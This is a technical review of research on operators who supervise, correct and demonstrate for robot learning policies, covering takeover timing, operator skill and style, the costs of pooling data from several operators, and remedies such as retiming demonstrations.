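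How much this matters depends on ρ, the correlation between the same person's takeover times in different tunnels. With four missions each, the printed *F* of 5.35 for timing becomes approximately

$$F=\frac{5.35}{1+3\rho}$$

With 24 degrees of freedom, *F* must exceed 3.40 to be significant at the 5 percent level, which requires ρ to be below about 0.19. At ρ = 0.3, the *p*-value is 0.08. We would see a high ρ if operators had stable personal thresholds, so the more consistent their styles are, the less this study shows about experience.

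The effects on waypoint position and area covered are borderline even if ρ is zero:

| Effect of expertise on | Printed *F* | Printed *p* | *p* with 24 degrees of freedom and ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover timing | 5.35 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Waypoint position | 3.40 | 0.037 | 0.050 |
| Area covered afterwards | 2.97 | 0.036 | 0.052 |

The area analysis includes the unaided robot as a fourth group, and its degrees of freedom add up if the robot is counted as one extra participant. Some printed values are also inconsistent with each other. The averages and standard deviations for confidence give an *F* of about 9, not the printed 23.29, though 9 would still be significant. The overall *p* of 0.036 for area is hard to reconcile with the pairwise *p*-values, some of which the paper reports as below 0.001.

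The experienced group also had only five participants, so one unusual person would shift its average by a fifth of that person's deviation. These participants had used this simulator for one to five years and probably knew how often the robot recovers without help. They may have waited longer because they knew this robot, and might take over much earlier with an unfamiliar one. The finding that novices take over earlier is plausible and fits the reasons participants gave, but a larger study with a proper repeated-measures analysis could still overturn it.

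### Comparing skill when timing is fixed

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, comes closer to isolating skill. They used the data from the 27 participants to build simulated novices and experts, who differed in where they placed waypoints but always responded immediately to the robot's requests. When the robot asked for help according to a fixed rule, it took an average of 70.5 seconds to get going again with expert waypoints and 100.6 seconds with novice ones. With a learned rule for asking, the times were 29.1 and 41.2 seconds. Under both rules, the robot took about 40 percent longer with novice waypoints, a difference that reaction time can't explain.

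The comparison is partly circular, however, because the researchers assigned each intermediate participant to the novice or expert group according to how well they performed. The 40 percent figure therefore reflects the difference between good and bad waypoints more than the effect of operator experience.

### Grading corrections one action at a time

Teegavarapu and colleagues studied eight participants, all familiar with remote control, and did not group them by experience. The participants used a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions, to steer a simulated arm while it was learning to lift, place and fit objects. About 40,000 of the 200,000 recorded steps were corrections.

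To grade them, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, along with an estimate $Q^*(s,a)$ of how well things go if the robot takes action *a* in situation *s* and the reference policy acts from then on. The only reward is for finishing the task, and each step of delay multiplies it by the discount factor γ. The value of an action therefore shrinks with $n(s,a)$, the number of steps to success after taking it, and we can convert values back into steps:

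$$\text{suboptimality}=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}=\frac{\log_\gamma Q^*(s,a)}{\log_\gamma Q^*(s,a^*)}$$

Here $a^*$ is the reference policy's action. A score of 1 means the action was as good as the reference, and 2 means it doubled the time to success. Corrections scored 3.16 on average, and full demonstrations scored 1.91. In the coffee task, if the pod could be in the holder within 20 steps, an average correction would increase that to about 63 steps and an average demonstration action to about 38.

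This probably overstates how badly people correct. Takeovers begin in awkward situations, while much of a demonstration passes through easy ones, so the two averages cover situations of different difficulty. A correction may also score badly only because the reference policy does the task another way. Even a short hesitation close to success produces a high ratio. If two steps remain, a four-step pause gives a score of 3.

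Teegavarapu and colleagues also scored whole takeovers by how much closer they brought the robot to success per step. In 83 percent, the robot advanced more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30 percent it ended up further from success than when the person took over. Some of those were presumably sensible retreats, such as lifting the pod off the rim before trying again, but a method that copies every correction also copies the ones that didn't help.

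For pooling, the most useful comparison is between the correction and what the robot would have done in the same situation. The human action had the higher estimated value in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. The low end is close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Participants averaged about 5,000 correction steps each, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the whole range, although neighboring steps are similar and therefore provide less evidence than 5,000 independent steps would.

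The range also reflects differences between the robots, not only operator skill. Each robot learned from its own participant's corrections, so the robots were different by the end of training. Someone whose robot improves quickly has fewer obvious mistakes left to fix, so they may score lower. Ranking operators fairly would require all of them to correct the same frozen policy.

### One takeover model for everyone

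All eight participants took over after the robot had made less progress than usual. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a model in which the probability of a takeover depends on how the robot's prospects have changed over the last *k* steps:

$$P(\text{takeover at }t)=\begin{cases}p_1 & \text{if } V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})<\delta\\ p_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$V^*(s)$ is the value of a situation under the reference policy, and δ is the threshold for too little progress. They tried many combinations of *k* and δ and found that *k* = 9 and δ = −0.158 best predicted real takeovers. Because the threshold is negative, the fitted rule predicts a takeover only when the robot's prospects get clearly worse within nine steps, not when its progress merely stalls.

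On held-out data, the model caught about 61 percent of real takeover moments (a recall of 0.606), but people took over in only 17.5 percent of the moments it flagged (a precision of 0.175). Guessing at random at the observed rate gives 0.084 for both measures, and a model based on the quality of the robot's latest action has a precision of 0.114 and a recall of 0.449. Progress is therefore a better predictor than the quality of the latest action, but still an imprecise one. The figures imply that the model predicts a takeover in about 29 percent of all moments, while people took over in about 8 percent.

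Some of those errors may come from applying one threshold to different operators. Suppose a cautious operator takes over after a drop of 0.05 and a permissive one after a drop of 0.25. A shared threshold of 0.158 misses many of the cautious operator's takeovers and predicts many that the permissive operator never makes. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a single set of parameters for all participants and tasks because they wanted a general stand-in for human supervision. It works well in that role, ranking six learning algorithms in the same order as four real operators did, but it doesn't estimate any individual's threshold. Because each participant supervised three tasks, someone could use their data to make a first attempt, fitting δ to a person's takeovers on two tasks and checking whether it predicts takeovers on the third better than the shared value does.

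Such a threshold might not carry over to a different robot. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analyzed 3,585 physical corrections by 120 people, who could grab a robot arm as it put shapes into holes. Only 6.5 percent of first corrections came before the arm had completed 70 percent of its movement. Their earlier analysis of the same experiment found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. We would expect the opposite if trust simply made people more permissive.

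Wang and colleagues also fitted one model to everyone, and it predicted takeovers better when they left out the arm's distance from the goal. This is compatible with the progress model, because a robot far from the goal can be making good progress and one close to it can be stuck. Both studies found that people respond to the recent history of the movement as well as to the current moment.

### How much individuals differ

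The clearest evidence of a personal tendency to take over comes from ordinary driving. Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2017), in *Resuming manual control or not?*, had 23 BMW employees drive 35.5 km of motorway near Munich with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front. Drivers could switch it off, usually by braking, or override it by pressing the gas pedal. Individual drivers switched it off between 0 and 7 times and overrode it up to 30 times. (The printed average for overrides, 7.0, matches the two kinds of takeover added together, so the 30 may include both.)

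Raw counts like these are misleading, because some drivers spent nearly six times as long as others following another car with the system on. Varotto and colleagues therefore predicted takeovers second by second from conditions such as speed, distance to the car ahead and nearby ramps, and added a term for each driver. In the same conditions, a driver one standard deviation above the average had nearly six times the odds of taking over as a driver one standard deviation below it.

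Experience explained little of this. Familiarity with driver assistance made no significant difference once the model included the other factors. Each additional decade of driving reduced overrides by a bit more than a third, but did not reduce switch-offs. Drivers who often switched the system off also tended to override it often (the correlation between the two tendencies was 0.9). Caution could explain braking because a van might cut in, but not pressing the gas because the car is too slow, so some people may just like being in control. However, each person drove only once, so the driver term also includes any effects of that day's traffic that the model left out. The study also didn't train a policy on the results.

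No published robot deployment log seems to give takeover rates for each operator. The closest evidence comes from small experiments like the one with three supervisors and a mug-hanging robot. Safety-driver records would be a natural substitute, but they tend to describe the vehicle or the driver under supervision rather than the safety driver. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analyzes 183 takeovers by safety drivers in cars that 25 trainees drove remotely around Las Vegas, over about 14,300 km. Takeovers fell steeply during a trainee's first 400 km. The analysis breaks them down by the trainee's experience and not by safety driver, and Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the takeovers were necessary.

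The same gap affects public statistics on self-driving cars. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that test drivers may differ in how readily they take over, and that takeover rates may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if the car hasn't changed. If a company replaces half its test drivers, its takeover rate could change even though the software is the same.

Operators also move differently when they make all the decisions themselves. In *TRIP-Bag* (Myers, Yamsani and colleagues, 2026), ten people with no experience of remote control used two robot arms to pull a toy egg apart over a bowl. Plots of where the two grippers met showed that each person had their own zone. These were full demonstrations, not takeovers, so they show differences in preferred method but not in thresholds for taking over. When one user did the task in several places, their zone shifted,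 mostly because the height and position of the equipment changed their posture. In a project where everyone always works at their own desk, apparent differences in style may therefore come partly from the physical setup, such as chair height.

### Early takeover as a sign of skill or judgment

An engineer with pooled data usually knows when each operator took over and would like to judge skill from that timing. The tunnel study suggests that early takeovers are only weak evidence of a novice, and in the motorway study, readiness to take over varied widely in ways that experience with the system didn't explain. Early takeovers can also go with better data, as they did for operators whose headsets showed the robot's planned motion. Filtering out operators who take over early would remove some beginners, but also skilled people who are cautious or better informed.

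Late takeovers are no more reliable as evidence about the operator. Jiang, Paris and colleagues also had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a real four-legged robot outdoors while checking photographs of objects it had detected. Participants found it hard to divide their attention. The robot explored an average of 678 square meters per session when a learned system alerted participants that it needed help, compared with 569 without alerts. In the sessions without alerts, participants probably waited at times because they were distracted, and someone who saw only the takeover times would mistake this for an expert's patience.

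Good risk judgment means taking over when the robot would otherwise have failed and leaving it alone when it would have recovered. Takeover times can't show this, because once an operator takes over, we no longer see what the robot would have done. In simulation, we can replay the same situation both ways. Jiang, Paris and colleagues replayed 40 situations both with and without a human waypoint, and found that help added 7.7 square meters of exploration on average. Doing this separately for each operator, and also replaying moments when they chose not to act, would show who takes over needlessly and who waits too long. This is much harder on a real robot, because nobody can exactly reproduce the pod's position and the arm's motion.

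## Experiments that mix full demonstrations from stronger and weaker operators

The most careful measurements of the harm from pooling come from full demonstrations rather than takeovers. Operators don't decide when to step in during a demonstration, so these experiments provide no evidence about takeover thresholds. They do provide evidence about the other two differences between operators, skill and preferred way of moving, which are easier to study when intervention timing can't affect the results.

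The exact figures may not apply to corrections. Takeovers often begin in awkward positions, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections scored worse than their demonstrations.

### Six operators with three labels

Much of this research relies on a single set of recordings, which Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) released as part of the robomimic benchmark in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Six people steered a simulated robot arm with a smartphone and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task, except for a two-armed task that they recorded in pairs. The researchers labelled two people as Better (experienced), two as Okay (adequate) and two as Worse (inexperienced).

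The relevant tasks are Can and Square. In Can, the arm moves a can from a large bin to a smaller one. In Square, it picks up a square nut and places it on a rod, which takes more precision. An average Square demonstration lasted about 9 seconds for the Better operators, 13 for the Okay ones and 18 for the Worse ones.

Mandlekar and colleagues compared ordinary behavior cloning, which chooses each action based only on the current situation, with a version whose network has a memory of the preceding steps. The success rates below, in percent, are for the best version of each policy during training, averaged over three runs. The last row comes from a separate dataset collected by one experienced operator.

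| Training data | Demonstrations | Square, no memory | Square, memory | Can, no memory | Can, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 56.7 | 92.0 |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 72.0 | 95.3 |
| Better | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 99.3 |
| Worse and Okay | 200 | 28.7 | 55.3 | 74.7 | 98.7 |
| Worse and Better | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 100.0 |
| Okay and Better | 200 | 56.7 | 74.0 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
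| All six operators | 300 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| One expert | 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 |

On the Square task, adding 100 Worse demonstrations to 100 Better ones lowered the success rate of policies without memory from 58.7 to 46.7 percent but raised that of policies with memory from 66.0 to 73.3 percent. Most of the six algorithms in the study did worse with the extra data.

Memory probably helps because the last few steps show which style of movement the robot is using. If it has been moving slowly, a policy with memory can continue slowly instead of choosing again between a slow and a fast operator at every step. The table fits this explanation, since on Square memory added about 5 points with one expert's data and about 25 points with data from all six operators. Outputting a mixture of several possible actions also helps. When Mandlekar and colleagues made the policy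 with memory output a single action instead, success on the multi-operator data fell substantially.

The two standard methods for reinforcement learning from fixed datasets did badly, even though they can use information about which actions led to success. On the mixture of Worse and Better demonstrations for Square, they succeeded 15.3 and 1.3 percent of the time. They also did poorly on a much easier test. For each of 100 starting positions in Can, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure in which the can flew out of the workspace. The two methods succeeded 44.7 and 6.0 percent of the time, compared with 70.0 percent for behavior cloning with memory, which imitates good and bad runs alike.

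The table doesn't show how useful a Worse demonstration is, because the mixed sets are twice as large as the unmixed ones. Some of the gain from 66.0 to 73.3 percent presumably comes from having more data of any kind. The single expert's 200 demonstrations match the mixture in size, but that expert was also faster than the Better group, so comparing the two changes both the skill and the number of operators.

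### An exchange rate between operators

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, directly measured how much demonstrations from weaker operators are worth relative to those from stronger ones. They took robomimic's recordings from the two Better and two Worse operators and trained a policy with memory on sets of different sizes and mixtures. On Square, they used eight sizes from 12 to 100 demonstrations and repeated the main comparisons with 24 training runs. Each final policy attempted the task from the same 100 starting positions. The researchers let every attempt run for up to 200 seconds and logged the time of the first success, so they could score the same attempt under any shorter time limit.

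Their central quantity is the data multiple *k(p)*, where *p* is the share of demonstrations that come from Worse operators. It states how many times as many demonstrations a set needs to reach the same success rate as an all-Better set. To estimate it, Guo and colleagues plotted the log-odds of success, ln(successes/failures), against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. They fitted parallel lines for the different mixtures and measured the horizontal distance between them:

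$$\ln k(p)=\frac{\bar z_0-\bar z_p}{\beta}$$

Here $\bar z_p$ is the average log-odds for a mixture, $\bar z_0$ is the average for the all-Better sets, and β is the lines' shared slope. For example, if the all-Worse line is 0.7 below the all-Better line and β is 1.6, the multiple is $e^{0.7/1.6}$, or about 1.55.

For Square, under robomimic's usual time limit of 25 seconds, about 62 Worse demonstrations are as useful as 40 Better ones, a multiple of about 1.55 (95 percent interval 1.39 to 1.73). This estimate assumes parallel lines, which is an approximation. The sets with Worse data improved somewhat more slowly as they grew, so the multiple may be higher for datasets larger than these.

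### Slow or unskilled

On Square, the Worse demonstrations were on average 1.93 times as long as the Better ones, and 13 of the 100 ran past 25 seconds. With a 25-second limit, even a policy that copied the Worse operators perfectly would sometimes run out of time.

Raising the time limit to 100 seconds lowered the all-Worse multiple from 1.55 to 1.11. Policies trained on 100 Worse demonstrations succeeded 35 percent of the time within 25 seconds and 52 percent within 100. Those trained on 100 Better demonstrations only rose from 55 to 57 percent, because nearly all their successes came within the first 25 seconds. Most of the apparent difference in quality on Square therefore arose because policies trained on Worse demonstrations were slower.

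After Guo and colleagues removed the near-motionless steps from the recordings, the Worse demonstrations were still 1.81 times as long as the Better ones, so hesitation did not account for most of the slowness. Policies trained on the Worse data were also slower. Among attempts that needed only one grasp, they took 1.95 times as long from grasp to success as policies trained on the Better data.

On Can, by contrast, the all-Worse multiple fell only from 1.88 to 1.61 with the longer limit, so most of the gap has a cause other than finishing late. This is a bit surprising given robomimic's results, where the policy with memory scored 92.0 percent on the Worse data and 99.3 percent on the Better data. But those scores are for the best version from training. Guo and colleagues averaged over the last five saved versions of each policy and found 69 percent for Worse data and 93 percent for Better.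 Picking the best version seems to hide much of the harm, and a team without a simulator usually can't test every version.

Speed is hard to classify among the three properties of an operator, because a slow operator may be clumsy or may prefer to move carefully. For a factory with a deadline, slow policies are worse whatever the reason. Even with a limit of 100 seconds, the all-Worse policies on Square achieved 26 percent fewer successes per unit of running time. But for a home robot that is allowed a minute to load a cup, the same data could be almost as good as an expert's.

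### The extra cost of mixing

Suppose each demonstration kept the value it has among demonstrations from its own group. A Better one counts as 1 and a Worse one as 1/*k(1)*, so a mixture has the average value

$$\frac{1}{k_{\mathrm{add}}(p)}=(1-p)+\frac{p}{k(1)}$$

For a half-and-half set on Square at 25 seconds, this is 0.5 + 0.5/1.55, or about 0.82. The set should therefore need 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set, a multiple that Guo and colleagues call the additive prediction. The measured multiple was 1.37, so the mixed set needed 13 percent more demonstrations than predicted (interval 6 to 21 percent). They call this percentage the excess.

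The excess barely changed with the time limit, even as the gap between the two groups almost closed. Converting their multiples for Square into the number of demonstrations needed to match 40 Better ones gives:

| Time limit | All Worse | Half and half, predicted | Half and half, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 62 | 49 | 55 |
| 40 seconds | 52 | 45 | 51 |
| 100 seconds | 44 | 42 | 48 |
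| 200 seconds | 43 | 42 | 47 |

At the longer time limits, the mixed set needs more demonstrations than the all-Worse set. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, the success rate was 57 percent for the all-Better set, 52 percent for the all-Worse set and 47 percent for the mixed set. Replacing half of the Worse demonstrations with Better ones thus lowered success by 5 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 9.

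If each demonstration had a fixed value, the average for a mixed set would lie between the averages for the two groups, so the demonstrations must interfere with each other in some way. Copying the Worse operators' bad habits doesn't explain the result, because the mixed policies succeeded less often than the all-Worse policies even though they paused less and grasped the nut a second time less often. But the reversal depends on the number of demonstrations. With 24 demonstrations, the mixed and all-Worse policies performed almost equally, with 246 and 245 successes in 2,400 attempts.

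On Can, the half-and-half set needed 9 percent more demonstrations than predicted at both 25 and 100 seconds. The interval runs from 1 to 17 percent, so the evidence there is weaker.

Guo and colleagues also tried a diffusion policy, a newer type that generates whole sequences of actions and can represent several distinct sequences. It did much better than the older policy in every condition they compared. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, it succeeded 76 percent of the time on Better data and 75 percent on Worse data. Its excess at 25 seconds was about 10 percent, but the interval includes zero. With only eight training runs and two dataset sizes, the older policy's excess wasn't distinguishable from zero either, so we don't know whether diffusion policies avoid the harm from mixing.

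### Do long demonstrations get too much weight?

The excess may arise because Robomimic's training procedure draws short sequences at random from all the recordings, so a demonstration that lasts twice as long appears twice as often. In a half-and-half set for Square, Worse operators supply half of the demonstrations but 66 percent of the training sequences.

Guo and colleagues tested this by training 576 further policies. They used the usual procedure for half of them. For the other half, they first drew a demonstration at random, with each equally likely, and then a starting point within it. The excess at 25 seconds was 15 percent with the usual procedure and 14 percent with equal chances. The comparison is imprecise, and the true change could be about 12 percent in either direction, but equal weighting didn't remove the problem. Unequal weights also couldn't explain why policies trained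 on the mixture did worse than those trained on either source alone.

The researchers gave every demonstration the same weight, but demonstrations from different operators still interfered with each other. This matters for pooled corrections because balancing the operators' contributions is an obvious remedy for such interference.

### Pooling two good operators

Mixing skill levels may not be the main problem. On Square, policies trained on 40 demonstrations from one Better operator outperformed policies trained on 20 from each of the two Better operators. The difference was 0.60 in log-odds (interval 0.20 to 0.99), which would raise a 25 percent success rate to 38 percent. The pooled set needed roughly 40 percent more demonstrations to match a single operator's set.

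Pooling the two Worse operators seemed to cause a smaller loss (0.34 in log-odds, with an interval that just includes zero). The 13 percent excess is in addition to these losses, because the all-Better and all-Worse sets already contain two people each. The half-and-half set needed about 50 percent more demonstrations than predicted from training on each operator alone.

The excess is also hard to interpret because the unmixed sets contain two operators and the mixed set four, so some of the 13 percent may result from having more people, whatever their skill. Guo and colleagues kept the number at two by training policies on pairs of one Better and one Worse operator. The results varied greatly. In the table, the first column of percentages gives predictions based on each group's average value. The second uses each person's own value and also accounts for the loss the researchers found from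 pooling the two Better operators.

| Pair | Excess over group prediction | Excess over individual prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First Better, first Worse | 32% | 9% |
| Second Better, first Worse | 19% | 11% |
| First Better, second Worse | −1% | 2% |
| Second Better, second Worse | −21% | −10% |

The last pair needed a fifth fewer demonstrations than the group averages predicted. Most of this spread disappears in the second column, where every interval includes zero. The first Worse operator's demonstrations were worth much less than the second's. It took about 2.5 of the first operator's demonstrations to match one from an average Better operator, compared with 1.4 of the second's.

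By this measure, one of the Okay operators was also less useful than the second Worse operator, with a multiple of 1.58, though each figure comes from only three training runs. The labels describe experience, which is a rough guide to the value of someone's data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) likewise reports that the robomimic demonstrations people rate highest don't necessarily produce the best policies.

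All of these results come from four operators. The intervals measure how much the results vary when training is repeated on the same recordings, not how much they would vary with other operators. Four different operators could easily produce an excess of 5 percent or 30 percent.

### Why adding Worse data still helped

The finding that mixing hurts performance seems to contradict robomimic's result that the policy with memory improved when it received Worse data. Guo and colleagues also saw success rise every time they added an equal number of Worse demonstrations to all-Better sets of 12, 16, 32 and 40.

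Both results are correct because they come from different comparisons. The excess compares sets of the same total size, so each Worse demonstration replaces a Better one, while adding Worse demonstrations to a set keeps all the Better ones. With the 25-second multiple of 1.37, 80 half-and-half demonstrations are equivalent to 80/1.37, or about 58, Better ones. This is more than the 40 that the team started with and less than the 80 it would have had if Better operators had recorded them all.

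Interference still makes the added demonstrations less valuable. At the all-Worse exchange rate, the 40 new demonstrations would have been worth about 26 Better ones (40/1.55), but they added the equivalent of about 18.

Doubling a Better set with Worse data therefore helps as long as the half-and-half multiple is below 2. The policy with memory is well under that limit. Robomimic's policy without memory must have been over it, since 200 mixed demonstrations gave it a lower success rate than 100 Better ones. Whether extra data from a weak operator does any harm can thus depend on the policy as much as on the operator. (Guo and colleagues cite earlier work by Gandhi and colleagues in which the effect also depended on who had recorded the additional demonstrations.)

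The decision changes again when a team has to pay for new data, because Worse demonstrations take longer to record and are worth less. On Square with a 25-second limit, Guo and colleagues calculate that hiring Worse operators instead of Better ones would save money only if the Worse operators earned less than a third of the Better operators' hourly pay. To save money when extending an existing Better set, they would have to earn less than about a quarter. With a 100-second limit, these thresholds rise to 47 and 35 percent. Existing data costs nothing more to record, so discarding it is hard to justify if the policy can use it.

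### Speed differences as conflicting labels

Guo and colleagues suggest that the interference may have a cause described in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Many current policies predict a chunk of future actions at once, such as the next second of movement. If two operators follow the same path at different speeds, the policy is trained on two different chunks for the same starting situation. The slow operator's chunk covers only the first part of the path, while the fast operator's covers all of it.

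Suppose the coffee pod hangs 8 cm above the holder. A fast operator lowers it in 0.8 seconds and opens the gripper. A slow operator takes twice as long, so after 0.8 seconds the pod still has 4 cm to go. Either chunk works on its own, but a policy that combines the slow descent with the early release drops the pod from 4 cm above the holder.

Shi and colleagues considered two simple fixes and rejected both. Making every movement equally fast would ruin tasks that need a slow phase, such as inserting a plug. Stretching every demonstration to the same total length wouldn't help with an operator who rushes one part and dawdles over another. Instead they trained a separate network to predict the usual amount of movement for each situation, by minimizing

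$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\mathrm{ARM}(o_t)-v(a_{t:t+T})\right)^2\right]$$

ARM stands for action rate model, $o_t$ is what the robot observes, and *v* measures how much the robot's hand moves during a chunk of *T* steps. For each training example, the method then looks for the length *L* at which the recorded movement comes closest to the prediction:

$$L=\arg\min_L\left|\mathrm{ARM}(o_t)-v(a_{t:t+L})\right|$$

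It limits *L* to between 0.5*T* and 1.5*T*, then stretches or compresses the selected movement to fill *T* steps. This speeds up slow demonstrations by taking a longer piece of their path, and slows down fast ones by taking a shorter piece. The paths don't change, so an approach from the left still comes from the left.

Shi and colleagues tested this on a real two-armed robot that poured water, folded shorts, made a sandwich and wiped a table. The people who ran the trials did not know which policy they were testing. The average score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, rose from 0.46 to 0.53 when the researchers retimed the data for both the initial and the task-specific training. Without retiming, they needed 2.5 times as much initial training data to get a similar gain. In task-specific training for the sandwich and the table, 60 retimed demonstrations gave better results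 than 120 ordinary ones.

These results show that inconsistent speed harms policies, but not that the inconsistency comes from differences between operators. The same person also speeds up and slows down, and the method removes that variation too. Shi and colleagues also didn't measure the extra harm from mixing operators. Neither team ran the direct test, which would be to retime robomimic's Better and Worse demonstrations and see whether the 13 percent effect disappears.

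Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) also tested the general idea in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*. Their model predicts a range of plausible speeds for each part of a path, and they retime every demonstration to the same point in that range. On 120 simulated tasks, policies trained on the retimed demonstrations succeeded more often than policies trained on the original timing and then sped up uniformly to match. Both sets of policies ran equally fast, so the benefit must have come from the more consistent timing rather than the extra speed.

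Operators who work at different overall speeds may also agree on which parts of a task to do relatively quickly or slowly. *AdaTempo* (2026) compares operators' relative pace across a task and gives less weight to the parts on which they disagree. Policies that used this shared pacing ran up to 3.57 times faster. A slow operator's data may therefore still help show where the robot needs to take care.

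The speed explanation fits two results from the four operators in Guo and colleagues' experiments. It correctly predicts that the excess persists under longer time limits, because extra time at the end doesn't remove the conflict from the training data. It also fits the harm from pooling within each group. Policies trained on a single Better operator's data typically finished Square in 7.6 seconds for one operator and 11.2 for the other, and pooling those two operators' data hurt performance substantially. For the Worse operators, the times were 18.5 and 18.8 seconds, and pooling seemed to do less harm.

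The mixed pairs fit the speed explanation less well. Their speeds differed more than those of the two Better operators, by factors of about 1.7 to 2.5, so they should have interfered more. After accounting for each person's own value, Guo and colleagues found no clear sign of this. But with so few operators and such wide intervals, speed remains a plausible partial explanation.

It is also unclear how common conflicting labels are. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found few situations in standard simulated benchmarks where the valid actions in a dataset form clearly separate groups, and policies that predict a single action remained competitive there. This suggests mainly that conflicts such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right are uncommon in those benchmarks. Speeds can vary continuously, without forming separate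 groups, and still give a policy inconsistent targets. The benchmark finding is also hard to reconcile with robomimic's finding that single-action policies did markedly worse on data from several people.

### Different paths to the same target

Shi and colleagues leave differences in path alone because they regard them as legitimate strategies that a policy should learn. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, tested how much of this variety is useful. Their measure first removes everything except the shape of a movement. It places 50 points at equal distances along each path, so speed drops out, and then shifts, rotates and scales the paths so that they all end at the same target and have the same distance between start and end. It summarizes the remaining variety as

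$$H_G=\ln d_{\mathrm{eff}}+\ln\sum_j\lambda_j$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the *j*-th independent way in which the shapes differ, and $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective number of such ways. If the shapes vary equally in four independent ways, $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 4. If one kind of variation dominates, it is close to 1.

In simulation, Luo and colleagues used a motion planner to generate demonstrations that passed through a point on a circle above the target. Entropy was 2.90 for nearly straight descents. On the widest circle, it was 3.00 when the paths always came from the same side and 3.67 when they came from random sides. The measure therefore increases much more when demonstrations take different routes than when they all take the same long detour.

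For policies trained from scratch, success tended to rise and then fall as variety increased. With a little variety, the policy learned to handle more positions, but with too much, it learned several incompatible routes for the same situation. The best amount of variety was lower with more data or an easier task. For a large, extensively pretrained policy, success fell almost steadily as variety increased.

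Three people then recorded demonstrations on a real arm at five levels of variety, with 100 demonstrations per level. Success at stacking cubes showed the same rise and fall. For two easier tasks, placing a toy in a basket and opening a drawer, success only declined. Luo and colleagues varied the paths on purpose and did not compare one operator with several, so the experiment doesn't measure pooling directly. But the results suggest that operators with different preferred methods can help a weak policy and hurt a strong one.

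The result can't explain the excess that Guo and colleagues found, or rule out speed as its cause, because the measure ignores speed by design. It is still relevant to corrections, because operators usually correct a policy that can already do most of the task and often has had a lot of previous training. If the same pattern holds for corrections, a second operator's different route is more likely to harm the policy's training than to help it, even when both operators are experts.

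## Experiments with several supervisors correcting robots

Demonstrations from different people can interfere with each other, even though demonstrators don't have to decide when to intervene. Testing whether corrections also interfere would require training one policy on corrections from several operators, both cautious and permissive, who choose when to take over. Each existing experiment with several supervisors leaves out or doesn't measure at least one of these conditions.

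### Three operators with three policies

Mandlekar and colleagues had three people supervise the simulated coffee machine task, but didn't pool their data. Each operator recorded 30 demonstrations to train a starting policy, then supervised only that policy and its successors for three rounds. Averaged across operators, policies trained with IWR, which gives corrections and robot actions equal total weight, succeeded 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.6 percent for HG-DAgger. The experiment shows that IWR's advantage holds up with different people, but not what happens when their data are merged.

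Nearly all of that advantage comes from the training rule. IWR still reached 85.6 percent when trained on the data operators collected while supervising HG-DAgger policies, while HG-DAgger reached only 71.6 percent when trained on the data from the IWR rounds.

We can't tell whether the three operators had different thresholds for intervening, because in every round each of them continued until their corrections amounted to about a third of their demonstration data. A permissive operator would have had to watch more runs than a cautious one, but would have ended up with as many corrections. The spread of the results was 3.5 percentage points for the starting policies, 8.9 after the first round of IWR and 15.3 after the first round of HG-DAgger. This may be a sign that the corrections differed, but unstable retraining would produce the same pattern.

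Mandlekar and colleagues expected IWR to suit crowdsourced data from many operators but left testing this to future work. They could have made a first attempt with their existing recordings by training a policy on a third of each operator's data and comparing it with one trained on all of a single operator's data. The study by Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test pooled data either, because each of the eight participants corrected a separate robot that learned only from that participant.

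### Five racing experts from one program

In *MEGA-DAgger*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023) merged corrections from several supervisors and tried to resolve the conflicts between them. In their simulated race, a car with a laser scanner learns to overtake an opponent. Five experts take turns watching the car and take control when it gets into trouble. As in HG-DAgger, only the corrections go into the training data.

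The five experts are programs rather than people, and all run the strategy that won a 2022 race for small autonomous cars, which follows one lane and switches to the other when the opponent is in the way. To make them imperfect, the researchers had each program reverse its steering with a probability of one half, using a different random seed for each. The five therefore share a preferred method and, as far as the paper describes them, a rule for taking over, but differ in where they make mistakes.

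A filter first removes dangerous corrections. It relies on a barrier function, which is supposed to be positive when the car is at a safe distance from an obstacle and negative when it is too close. The paper prints it as

$$h=(x^e-x^p)^2-(y^e-y^p)^2-\alpha^2$$

where $(x^e,y^e)$ is the position of the learning car, $(x^p,y^p)$ is the position of the obstacle and α is the minimum safe distance, set to 0.42. The first minus sign must be wrong, because a squared distance is the sum of the two squares. As printed, an obstacle one unit away along the *x*-axis gives *h* = 0.82, and an obstacle one unit away along the *y*-axis gives −1.18. With a plus sign, both give 0.82. This is probably a misprint, since a filter that used the printed formula would reject a lot of safe driving alongside the opponent, which overtaking requires.

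The filter then calculates a safety score from two successive values of *h*:

$$\sigma_t=h_{t+1}-(1-\gamma)h_t,\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

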